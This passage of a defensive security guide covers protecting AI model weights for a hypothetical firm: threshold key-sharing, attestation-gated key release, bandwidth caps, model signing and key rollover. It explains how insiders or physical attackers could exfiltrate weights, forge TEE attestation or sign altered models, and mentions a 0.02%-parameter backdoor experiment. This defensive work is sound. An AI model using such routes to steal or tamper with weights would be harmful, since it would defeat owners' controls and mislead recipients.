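IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff bypass the officers' quorum and drill open the deposit boxes, while being filmed, if officers cannot attend and existing signatures are about to expire. The officers therefore make secret use of the key difficult, but they can't physically stop the operator from using it openly. That is reasonable for the root zone, where a long failure to sign would disrupt the internet and the operator can replace a misused key. Northmere should not copy this exception for its weight key, because filming the decryption would not recover a stolen copy of the weights.

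The pace also differs, since IANA only has to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, whereas engineers may load a model every week. A ceremony would suit Northmere's recovery shares and the signing of major releases better than routine decryption.

### The chances of theft and loss

Raising the threshold makes theft harder and loss more likely. Suppose an attacker compromises each holder independently with probability p over some period, such as a year, and each holder is unavailable with probability q when the company needs the key. An attacker succeeds by compromising at least t holders. The key becomes unusable if at least n − t + 1 are unavailable, because fewer than t remain. The binomial formula gives both probabilities:

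```
P(compromised) = sum from k = t to n         of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)
P(unusable)    = sum from k = n−t+1 to n     of C(n,k) × q^k × (1−q)^(n−k)
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For 4-of-7 with p = 5%, there are 35 groups of four, so the chance that an attacker compromises exactly four holders is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or about 0.000188. The chance of exactly five adds 0.000006, and six or seven add almost nothing. The total chance of compromising at least four is therefore 0.000194, or about 0.02%.

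| Scheme | Compromised, if p = 5% | Unusable, if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Moving from 2-of-5 to 4-of-7 makes compromise more than 100 times less likely and an unusable key about six times more likely. That is a good trade for a weight key, since a company can usually wait for an absent holder but can't undo a theft. ICANN's 5-of-7 rule for recovery shares requires one more holder, which makes sense for a backup that people rarely need.

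IANA used a similar calculation to design its combinations of people so that, if 5% of them are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. The officers' 3-of-7 rule alone gives 0.38%, far above that target, so most of the protection has to come from the other roles. If only one administrator and one witness are eligible, multiplying the chances for all the roles gives 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.0038, or about 9 in 100 million, where 0.0975 is the chance that at least one of two safe controllers is dishonest. More eligible administrators or witnesses would raise this chance of collusion.

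Losses can also build up unnoticed. If each recovery holder has a 10% chance of losing their share each year and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that a 5-of-7 backup is unusable grows from 2.6% after one year to about 29% after three. IANA guards against this by requiring every recovery holder to prove each year that they still have their share. A company that finds a share missing can replace the whole set by resharing.

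### When one event reaches several holders

All these figures assume that one holder's compromise says nothing about another's. This is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises all seven holders at once, such as a malicious update to an app they all use, a corrupt administrator at their shared employer or an intruder in the building where they all keep their shares. The probability of compromise becomes:

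```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000194 = 0.0102, or about 1%
```

That is more than 50 times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Adding holders would barely reduce the total. A 6-of-11 scheme would cut the independent part from 0.02% to 0.0006%, but the total would still be about 1%. Northmere would reduce it far more by halving the chance of the shared event.

Most shared causes affect some holders and not others, so a company can list the causes and count how many holders each one affects. No cause should affect more than t − 1 holders, to prevent theft, or more than n − t, to prevent loss. Under a 4-of-7 rule, both limits are three. For a 5-of-7 backup, the limits are four for theft and two for loss.

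Northmere fails this test. Four of its seven key-holders are company executives, so an attacker who compromised the system that manages staff laptops could gain four approvals. The chief executive could also pressure three subordinates into approving a transfer. The outside trustee and two non-executive directors could still cancel it, but only if they use their own devices and accounts. Replacing one executive with another outsider would reduce the number of executives to three.

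ICANN has a stricter employment rule, which bars people directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign from serving as crypto officers or recovery holders. It also spreads the holders across countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for each of two sites, with each group drawn from seven countries, and seven recovery holders from six countries. Two of the recovery holders are from the United States, and the other five would be just enough without them. A company worried about legal orders should count countries in the same way, including where each holder lives and where they keep their share.

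Seven people's shares don't provide seven separate barriers if one administrator controls all the servers that store them. Narasimhan notes that in his own demonstrations, all the parties run inside a single program, and one part of the program can reach another's share. Holders should therefore keep their shares on devices with different owners and administrators, and preferably from different manufacturers.

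Using different manufacturers doesn't always make theft harder. Thiergart and colleagues apply what the US National Security Agency calls the "Rule of Two" to network links between sites, placing two encryption devices from different suppliers one after the other, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. But if a company stores a full copy of its key in each of two makes of HSM, an attacker only has to break the weaker one. The second make protects against a supplier's product failing or disappearing from the market, but it also gives attackers another device to target. Splitting a key into shares across different makes can help protect against both theft and the loss of a product, as long as no make holds enough shares to rebuild the key or to block its use.

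Holders should also avoid gathering all in one place, since an accident or a raid could then affect everyone. Recovery at Northmere would need only five of the seven holders to be present, so the other two could stay away. Distance makes meetings harder to arrange, however. According to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, four officers attended the April 2025 ceremony on the US east coast, one more than the quorum, and IANA reserved the day after the following ceremony as well, in case it had to postpone. Distance matters less for cancelling a transfer, which doesn't require a meeting.

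## Encrypted weights, and what a transfer cannot take back

Splitting a key among several people protects it in storage, but a machine must have the decrypted weights in its memory to run the model. A developer therefore also has to control which machines can decrypt the weights and what software those machines run.

### From the stored file to a running model

A common way to encrypt a large file uses two keys. Northmere would encrypt the weight file with a data key, a random key made for that one copy, and then encrypt the data key with the weight key. The encrypted data key can be stored next to the file, since it is useless without the weight key. The HSM that holds the weight key decrypts the data key, and another machine uses it to decrypt the weights.

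With two keys, the HSM handles 32 bytes instead of terabytes. Northmere can also replace the weight key quickly, because it only has to re-encrypt the short data key. Someone who already has the data key and a copy of the encrypted file can still decrypt the weights after the replacement. Northmere could encrypt the weights again under a new data key, but that would protect only the new copies.

The data key has to go to a machine that will run the model, and that machine could leak it. Confidential computing aims to reduce this risk with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a temporary key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor explainer from Confidential AI, points out that machines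 restart often, so they need a way to share longer-lived secrets.

A key broker, a service that releases keys, can supply those secrets after checking each machine's attestation. The attestation contains measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine has loaded, and a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The broker releases the key only if the evidence matches a policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for a company that lets someone else run its model:

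1. The model provider builds and signs the software, encrypts the model and writes the key-release policy.
2. The operator of the machine starts that software in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system.
3. A verifier sends a new random number. The machine returns evidence about its processor, GPU and software that includes this number, so nobody can replay an old response.
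4. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values, and rejects it if, for example, the firmware is unfamiliar or a security feature is off.
5. The broker checks the result and the requester's identity, then sends the key over a secure channel.
6. The machine decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the weights must stay encrypted whenever they are outside the confidential virtual machine, and that the system must withhold the key if any check fails.

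### Whoever controls the policy controls the weights

An engineer at Northmere could write a program that copies decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, then add the program's measurement to the policy. The broker would send the data key to that program, and every check would pass. The seven key-holders would see no proposal, because the weight key and its holder would not change. The engineer could also add a fake manufacturer certificate to the verifier's trusted list and sign made-up evidence.

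This is another reason to send every policy change through the queue, even though each software update produces a new measurement and would have to wait 14 days. If new software could receive the data key after 24 hours, an attacker with enough approvals could get the weights after 24 hours, however long it takes to change the holder.

One way to reduce the inconvenience is to keep the software that touches readable weights small, so that it rarely needs an update. In the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the isolated networks that hold the weights, called "Weight Enclaves", contain only necessary software, and most research experiments run outside them.

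### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open specification for attaching a key-release policy to a model. The specification is for developers who must send weights to a customer's own servers. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. Both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign the file.

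Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes two of its protections in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it trusts in advance, so a customer cannot substitute another policy, even one with valid signatures. The requesting machine also includes a temporary public key in its attestation, and the broker encrypts the model key with it, so someone who passes on another machine's evidence would receive a key they cannot read. Siddique cautions that an approved measurement only identifies the software. Attestation does not remove a weight-export function from an approved program, so somebody still has to review the code.

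OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company's public demonstration is far more limited. The demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

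When Siddique ran the demonstration, it released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for an altered one. This is reasonable evidence that the policy logic works, but it doesn't test whether real hardware keeps the weights secret. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not independent certification.

Northmere could add its own waiting period to WCM by making the broker trust a new manifest only after the change has spent 14 days in the queue.

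### Phala's dstack

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe dstack, a system that includes the key-management service of their employer, Phala. The service checks a blockchain for the list of approved software. It derives each application's keys from a root key that is not tied to any particular machine, so an approved application can move to new hardware and still decrypt its data.

In the simpler version of dstack, every server in the key-management service has an identical copy of the root key, so an attacker needs to compromise only one server to get it. The other version splits the root key with Shamir's secret sharing.

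Approvals and delay are both optional. According to Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, an administrator's change takes effect immediately unless the owner adds a multi-signature wallet (an account that needs several people's signatures) and a timelock, which delays changes. For live systems, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with at least two-thirds of them approving each change. Anyone relying on a dstack application would need to check how its owner has set up approvals and delay.

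Once an owner adds the timelock, it also delays the removal of approved programs. If an approved program turns out to have a serious flaw, the service keeps sending it keys until the delay ends, which could take three days at the longest setting Phala recommends. Phala chose this so that nobody can change the rules without others seeing it first. It would be a poor choice for model weights, because a flawed program could leak them in hours. Northmere would want to withdraw approval from software faster than it grants it, even though an attacker might then use a withdrawal to take the model offline.

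Zhou and colleagues accept that attackers may break into some TEEs and partly rely on replacing keys to limit the damage. If the root key may have leaked, the service creates a new one, keeps both valid while applications re-encrypt their data, and then destroys the old one. This works well for a database that keeps changing, because the thief's copy goes out of date. A finished model's weights don't change, so a stolen copy remains just as useful after the key change.

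### Why the delay must come before decryption

Suppose Northmere's broker sent the data key to a proposed new holder on day one, and the key-holders cancelled the transfer on day three. By then, the new holder could have made a readable copy of the weights. The log would record what had happened, but the cancellation would not remove that copy.

Attestation alone doesn't prevent this, because a machine can be running exactly the right software for someone who has no right to the weights yet. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a draft proposal by an independent inventor, similarly notes that a protected environment may pass its checks at the start of a session although nobody has authorised a particular release of sensitive information from it. Das wants the system to check that authorisation at the exit and refuse the release if the check fails. The same check must cover every other way out,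 including debugging tools and direct memory access, or an attacker will use one of those.

Northmere's broker could apply both kinds of check like this:

```
release_data_key(request, evidence):
    require the current holder signed the request
    require evidence contains the broker's latest random number
    require evidence matches the current policy
    record the request in the log
    ask the HSM to decrypt the stored data key
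    encrypt the data key to the public key in the evidence
    send it
```

The current holder and the current policy change only when a proposal reaches "executed". A proposed holder therefore fails the first check throughout the waiting period, and newly proposed software fails the third.

During the 14 days, Northmere could deliver the encrypted file to the new holder's site and test the hardware there with a harmless model, leaving only the data key to send at the end. It should encrypt the delivered copy under a separate data key. If the key-holders cancel, Northmere can then make that copy unreadable by destroying every copy of that key, and doesn't have to trust the recipient to delete the file.

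### Use, an encrypted copy or a readable copy

Whether anyone can undo a transfer depends on what the new holder receives.

| What the new holder receives | Effect of cancelling before execution | Effect of revoking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model in a controlled environment | Use never begins | Stops further use, but the new holder keeps the answers already received |
| An encrypted copy without its data key | The copy stays unreadable while the key is safe | The same, and destroying the key makes this permanent |
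| A readable copy | The new holder never gets the copy | No technical effect |

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working example of the first arrangement. Mithril, a confidential-computing company, built it with the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The borrower runs a server whose TEE starts without a model. The TEE proves to the owner's server which software it is running, receives the model and then needs that server's permission before every query. In the demonstration, the borrower had a fixed number of queries, and the owner could stop all use by shutting down its own server. This was a proof of concept with a small medical model on an Intel processor, so it gives little indication of what the same design would cost for a frontier model on thousands of GPUs. The borrower's work would also stop whenever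 the owner's server failed.

WCM requires the machine to renew its permission at set intervals, rather than checking permission on every query. If the machine doesn't renew, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. With hourly renewals, a holder who lost permission could keep running the model for up to an hour. Siddique warns in the Agentic AI Foundation article that a program marking a key as wiped does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The owner also cannot recall answers the model has already given, and Das accepts that someone with ordinary access can still use them to train another model.

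The main danger with an encrypted copy is that the recipient can keep it for years in case somebody leaks the data key. Destroying the data key removes that danger, provided that no backup of it survives and nobody who can use the weight key kept the encrypted version of the data key.

Revocation does not work once someone has a readable copy of the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA note that the provider of a published model can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. A contract might require a recipient to delete a private model, but Northmere could not reliably check that every copy had been deleted.

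The same problem applies to the old holder. When Northmere moves the weight key from its head of infrastructure to its head of security, the head of infrastructure loses the right to decrypt the weights but keeps any readable copy they made while they had that right. Northmere can guard against this only beforehand, by never letting the holder export readable weights.

Proposals at Northmere should therefore state which of the three things the new holder will receive. A proposal to "give our cloud partner access to the model" could mean any of them, so key-holders who intend to approve only use on a controlled server might unknowingly approve a readable copy as well.

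### Outbound bandwidth as a physical delay

An attacker who gets past the broker still has to get the weights out of the building, and the draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data would slow that down. Thiergart and colleagues leave developers to set the cap based on the model's size and the attackers they expect.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. At 10 megabits a second:

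```
16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days
```

A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but makes the file a quarter of the size.

| Outbound limit | 16 bits per parameter (2 terabytes) | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
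| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

At a limit of 10 megabits a second, a compressed copy of the weights would be out in less than five days, although an uncompressed copy would take longer than Northmere's 14-day wait. To hold back the compressed copy for 14 days, Northmere would need a limit of about 3.3 megabits a second. At four bytes per token, that still allows about 100,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but might be too little for a popular public service.

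The draft standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and it calls for other controls where that isn't true. It also suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

Unlike the waiting period, this delay starts without anyone being notified. It helps only if someone detects the theft before the transfer finishes, so the draft also calls for monitoring traffic volumes and checking ordinary outputs for hidden data. A careful thief would use only part of the allowance. Using a tenth of a 10-megabit connection, they would need 185 days to copy the full file, but attackers in RAND's strongest class have several years.

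The network limit also affects honest transfers. Under the draft standard, each Weight Enclave sits in a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave, so a developer has to carry the weights to another site on encrypted physical media. That would suit a staged transfer, since Northmere could deliver the drive during the waiting period and withhold its data key. But an insider could also smuggle out a drive, and if the weights on it were readable, this would bypass the network limit completely.

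### Physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware

Releasing keys on attestation is safe only if attackers cannot forge the attestation. Academic researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can forge it at low cost.

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven presented Battering RAM, an attack that extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers. It required a hardware module that cost less than €50 and limited access to a server's motherboard. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) went further, using equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign reports describing an ordinary computer as a protected one. They also broke the TEE protection of applications that rely on dstack, and passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running work without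 TEE protection.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek notes, so a remote intruder could not use it directly. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

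Northmere's broker could not recognise the forgery. Pogorelec describes this limit in WCM, where a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. If the attacker could also make requests in the current holder's name, the broker would send them the data key. Nobody would have filed a proposal, so there would be no waiting period and nothing to cancel.

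The risk depends heavily on who physically controls the server. In Northmere's own data centre, an attacker would need an intruder or a dishonest technician to reach it. A partner running the model in its own building already has physical access. It also makes legitimate requests as the approved holder, so it could take its time attacking the hardware. Unless key-holders trust such a partner not to try, they should judge a proposal to let it "use" the model almost as strictly as a proposal to give it a readable copy. Confidential computing still helps against remote attackers and administrators without physical access.

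Some operators are adding checks on where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe one check that verifies that the hardware sits in a secure cloud facility, and another that accepts only individual processors the owner knows to be in safe places. With the second, an attacker couldn't buy a processor, extract its key and use it to request the weights, but would have to attack a processor on Northmere's list. Better hardware will take longer. Thiergart and colleagues say that new security features in AI chips need years of development.

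Sharing one key among many machines makes a single break-in much worse. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain that keeps the same master key in the TEE of every computer that validates its transactions. Breaking into one computer's TEE gave them the master key for the whole network. The version of dstack that copies its root key to every server has a similar weakness, which splitting the root key would reduce. Splitting the weight key does not protect a running model in this way, because the machines that run it must collectively hold the readable weights. Each extra site that runs the model therefore gives a physical attacker another place to steal the weights.

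## Changing the key that proves a release is genuine

Northmere can replace its weight key without telling anyone outside the company, because only its own systems use that key. But recipients check each release's signature against a public key they already trust, so a new signing key is useless until they trust the matching public key.

### What a signature on a model shows

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, runs a project that provides tools for signing models of any size or format. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others contributed to its specification, which came out in June 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the method. The tool hashes every file in the model and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which the developer signs. A recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

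Changing a single parameter changes a model's hash, so a hash check catches alterations that testing could easily miss. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

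A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed these exact files, not that the model is safe. If an insider at Northmere added a backdoor before signing, every recipient's check would still pass. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, also points out that this kind of signing covers stored files but not the training data or the model's outputs. A customer who uses a model through an online service therefore gets no proof of which file produced an answer.

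Model signing is still new. HiddenLayer, a security company involved in the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the specification. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software library, is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

### How a thief can name a false successor

The simplest way to change a signing key is to sign the new public key with the old key. Recipients verify the signature and switch to the new key. But anyone who has stolen the old key can sign a key of their own just as validly. Recipients who receive the thief's key first will accept forged releases and reject Northmere's, and they cannot tell from the signatures which new key is genuine.

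Software updaters deal with this problem by requiring more signatures, and the Domain Name System by requiring more time.

### The Update Framework: old and new keys both sign

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for limiting the damage that stolen keys can do to a software update system. It separates the key that signs releases from the keys that determine which release key to trust. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, a root file lists the trusted keys for each role and how many of them must sign. The "targets" role signs the hashes and sizes of the files users download.

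At Northmere, each of the seven key-holders could have a root key, with a threshold of four signatures, and the signing key would fill the targets role. If a thief stole only the signing key, four key-holders could replace it by signing a new root file.

The root keys themselves also change through a new root file. Each recipient's software starts with a root file it already trusts and does the following:

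```
update_root(trusted):
    while root file number (trusted.version + 1) exists:
        new = download that file
        require enough signatures on new from the keys listed in trusted
        require enough signatures on new from the keys listed in new
        require new.version == trusted.version + 1
        trusted = new
    require trusted has not expired
```

The signatures from the old set show that the previous holders agreed to the change. Those from the new set show that the new holders control their keys, much as the acceptance step does in Northmere's transfers. If Northmere replaces one of its seven root keys, four of the six remaining holders can satisfy both conditions. Replacing all seven takes four signatures from the old set and four from the new.

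The software has to go through the versions in order because distant versions may have no keys in common. A computer that has been offline since version 3 cannot check version 9 directly, but it can use the keys in version 3 to check version 4, then the keys in version 4 to check version 5, and so on. Northmere must therefore keep every old root file available. It should also destroy retired private keys, because the offline computer would still accept a forged version 4 signed with four keys from version 3.

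If a thief steals up to three of the seven root keys, four of the remaining holders can sign a root file that removes the stolen keys. A thief with four keys can sign a false root file, which the recipient's software accepts as soon as the thief delivers it, for example by taking over the download server. The software then accepts files signed with the thief's keys and rejects those signed with Northmere's. Northmere would have to get a new root file to each affected recipient by some other route, such as a new installation of the software.

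The same numbers apply to lost keys. If up to three are lost, the remaining holders can replace them, but if four are lost, nobody can sign a new root file. Recipients can keep using the current file until it expires, after which their software refuses further updates. Northmere has until the expiry date to reach them another way.

### RFC 5011: a new key waits 30 days

TUF has no waiting period, but the DNS standard known as RFC 5011 does. StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, set out how a resolver, a server that looks up names for users, can adopt a new trust anchor automatically. A trust anchor is a public key that the resolver trusts without further proof. The resolver regularly fetches the zone's list of keys and applies these rules:

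1. If the list contains a new key and has a valid signature from an existing trust anchor, a 30-day timer starts.
2. If a later list has a valid signature but lacks the new key, the resolver abandons that key. Should the key reappear, the 30 days start again.
3. If the owner revokes every trust anchor that vouched for the new key, the resolver abandons it too.
4. Once the 30 days are over, the resolver trusts the new key the next time it receives a validly signed list containing it.

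A failed lookup or an invalid signature doesn't reset the timer, so an ordinary network fault can't block a genuine change.

The owner can stop a false key without noticing it by continuing to publish the normal list, so a thief has to keep that list from reaching the resolver for the whole month. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) likewise notes that an attacker would need to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month.

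Resolvers can store the root zone's key list for up to two days, and under RFC 5011 they check again after half that time, which gives about 30 checks during the 30-day wait. If a thief had an independent 90% chance of intercepting each check, the chance of intercepting all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 99% it would be 74%. A thief who controlled the resolver's only internet connection could intercept every check, so the wait would give no protection.

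Model users don't usually check this often. Someone who downloads a model once and returns six months later might receive a false key on both visits, with no checks in between. Northmere could copy RFC 5011 only if its recipients ran software that regularly checked for key changes.

With *N* trusted keys, the scheme can survive the theft of up to *N* − 1, but not all *N*. The owner revokes the stolen keys, which takes effect as soon as a resolver receives the revocation, and signs with a remaining key. If there is only one trusted key, its theft leads to a deadlock. The owner can reset the timer on the thief's key, but wherever the thief can intercept lookups, they can also reset the timer on the owner's replacement. Users would then have to install a new trust anchor by hand or through a software update.

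A second trusted key that signs nothing in normal use avoids this deadlock. It has to be stored separately from the first, because a thief who reaches both keys at once defeats the scheme.

### What happened when the root zone changed its key

The root zone's key-signing key, which ICANN's affiliate uses in the ceremonies described earlier, has changed twice since 2010. The operators planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that a new feature had begun to produce confusing reports of which keys resolvers trusted. Some resolvers reported keys that the root zone had never used. Others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

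CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) called the data a known lower bound on the possible breakage and noted that there was no urgent security reason to change the key. The operators could therefore wait while they contacted software developers who had not added the new key, though if the key had been stolen, each month of delay would have given the thief more time.

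The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no failure close to the threshold for reversing the change. The community had agreed on that threshold beforehand, so nobody had to argue about it during an outage.

The operators intended to change the key every three years, but the next change came after eight. Wessels and Arends blame the HSMs and the pandemic, which disrupted the ceremonies. Staff generated a replacement key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the devices. They moved to another supplier's HSMs and generated a new key in 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the main dates for that key, and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives the date for revoking its predecessor.

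| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone, and resolvers start their timers |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |

In the resolvers' reports, adoption rose steeply after the first 30 days and passed 95% after about 500 days. Not all resolvers send these reports, and the reports count resolvers rather than users. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key in their configuration, seven years after it was revoked.

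According to JPRS, ICANN said on 15 October 2026 that the change had gone to plan, but that it was assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. Domain Brief's German newsletter *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also found no large public outage in the first days, but it described a mail administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered.

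In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) tested one failure. His ASUS router had the latest standard firmware, from August 2026, but trusted only the old key. The day after the key change, Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because the router rejected valid DNS answers for the image servers. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers handled the same names correctly, and so did the router when he bypassed validation for them. This is only one router, but the new key had been public in the root zone for 21 months, and a volunteer version of the firmware had included it since February.

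Automatic adoption also depends on the resolver keeping a record of the keys it has received. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warns that a resolver can lose this record during a migration or update. Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the directory where it stores its keys.

The signer can fail as well. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, changed a lower-level signing key on 5 May 2026. *5th of May getting in y/our way* (Koch, 2026) reports that the HSMs were using three different keys and only a third of the signatures were correct. Resolvers that checked signatures returned errors. DENIC fixed the problem by going back to the previous key, which was possible only because it still had that key. It had distributed the corrected zone less than four hours after the fault began.

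The root zone's key changes are good evidence that a long overlap gets a new key to most recipients. None of them followed a theft, so they don't show whether the 30-day wait would stop a determined thief.

### Making secret signatures visible

Thresholds and waiting periods work better when outsiders can see what a key has signed. A transparency log makes this possible by recording signatures in a public, append-only list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes using such a log for models. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate that is tied to the identity of a developer or an automated process and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature then go into the log, so a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model under the company's name.

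This removes the long-lived signing key, but whoever takes over the approved identity can still sign. Recipients also need to know which identity to accept, so changing it raises the same problem as changing a key.

The log described earlier for Northmere's transfers links each entry to the previous one. Public logs usually arrange hashes in a tree instead. They hash entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one hash covers everything. To prove that an entry is in a log of about a million entries, the operator supplies only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

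Suppose an insider signs an altered copy of a Northmere model and sends it to one customer. The signature is valid, and the customer has nothing to compare the copy with. If the customer's software rejects any model without proof of a log entry, the insider has to log the altered copy. The log would then contain two hashes for the same release, and anyone comparing it with Northmere's list of genuine releases could spot the extra one.

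Proposed key changes can go into the log too. If recipients refuse any new key until it has been in the log for 30 days, a thief can't prepare a replacement key in secret.

A dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to the customer and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the top hash only after checking that no earlier entry has been changed or removed. The customer's software would require signatures from several witnesses, so the operator would have to corrupt enough of them to maintain the second version. Somebody still has to read the log to detect unapproved releases. At Northmere, the outside trustee could compare it every day with the company's approved releases.

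A public log entry contains a hash, not the weights, but it still reveals that Northmere signed something and when. For unreleased models, the company might prefer a private log with outside witnesses.

### A plan for replacing Northmere's signing key

A planned replacement could go like this:

1. **Prepare.** Give recipients a root file with seven root keys and a threshold of four. Keep a spare signing key, which recipients already trust, in an HSM at another site.
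2. **Propose.** Put the new public key in a proposal, log it and send it through the usual 14-day queue.
3. **Publish.** Issue a root file that lists the new key as pending. Recipients' software checks daily and waits 30 days before trusting the key. A notice signed by any three root keys stops this wait, so a thief with four root keys can't simply push a false key through.
4. **Measure.** Count the recipients that trust the new key. Before the switch, agree on the level of failure that would reverse it.
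5. **Switch.** Sign a harmless test model on every HSM and verify each signature, then use the new key for real releases. Keep the old key for another 30 days in case the switch fails.
6. **Retire.** Sign the models still in use again with the new key, then revoke the old key and destroy it.

For the 30 days of step 5, recipients trust both keys, although only one signs releases. Northmere needs this overlap because recipients update at different times, whereas it can change who may use the weight key in a single step. If the recipients are mainly its own servers and a few partners, Northmere can inspect those machines one by one and shouldn't need the 21 months that ICANN did. People who download a published model are harder to reach, and some may never update.

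If someone steals the old key, Northmere should revoke it immediately, because waiting would help only the thief, and sign with the spare. Recipients already trust the spare, so Northmere doesn't have to exempt a new key from the 30-day wait.

The theft also casts doubt on the signatures of older models, which can stay in use for years. A thief can put a false date on a forged signature but cannot insert it into an earlier part of the log. Recipients can therefore keep accepting old signatures that entered the log before the theft and reject the rest. If Northmere doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to go through the log and publish a list of the entries it recognises.

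## What approvers agree to, and how approval fails

Replacing a signing key and moving the weight key both depend on people approving the right thing. A valid approval shows that someone used a key-holder's credential, but not that the key-holder understood the request or still wanted it when it was carried out. Thieves exploited this at two digital-asset firms, Bybit in 2025 and Drift in 2026.

### How two people approve one action

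Companies control everyday use of a key through multi-party authorisation, without a long wait. Suppose an engineer at Northmere needs to load a model onto new servers:

1. The engineer files a request that names the model, the servers, the action and the reason.
2. A colleague opens the request on their own device and checks that the work is real, for instance by finding the servers in the deployment plan.
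3. The colleague approves that exact request. The system rejects any attempt by the engineer to approve it.
4. The engineer gets access for a fixed time, such as two hours, after which the system withdraws it.
5. The system logs the request, the approval and what the engineer did with the access.

The time limit means that an attacker who takes over the engineer's account a week later finds no access waiting there.

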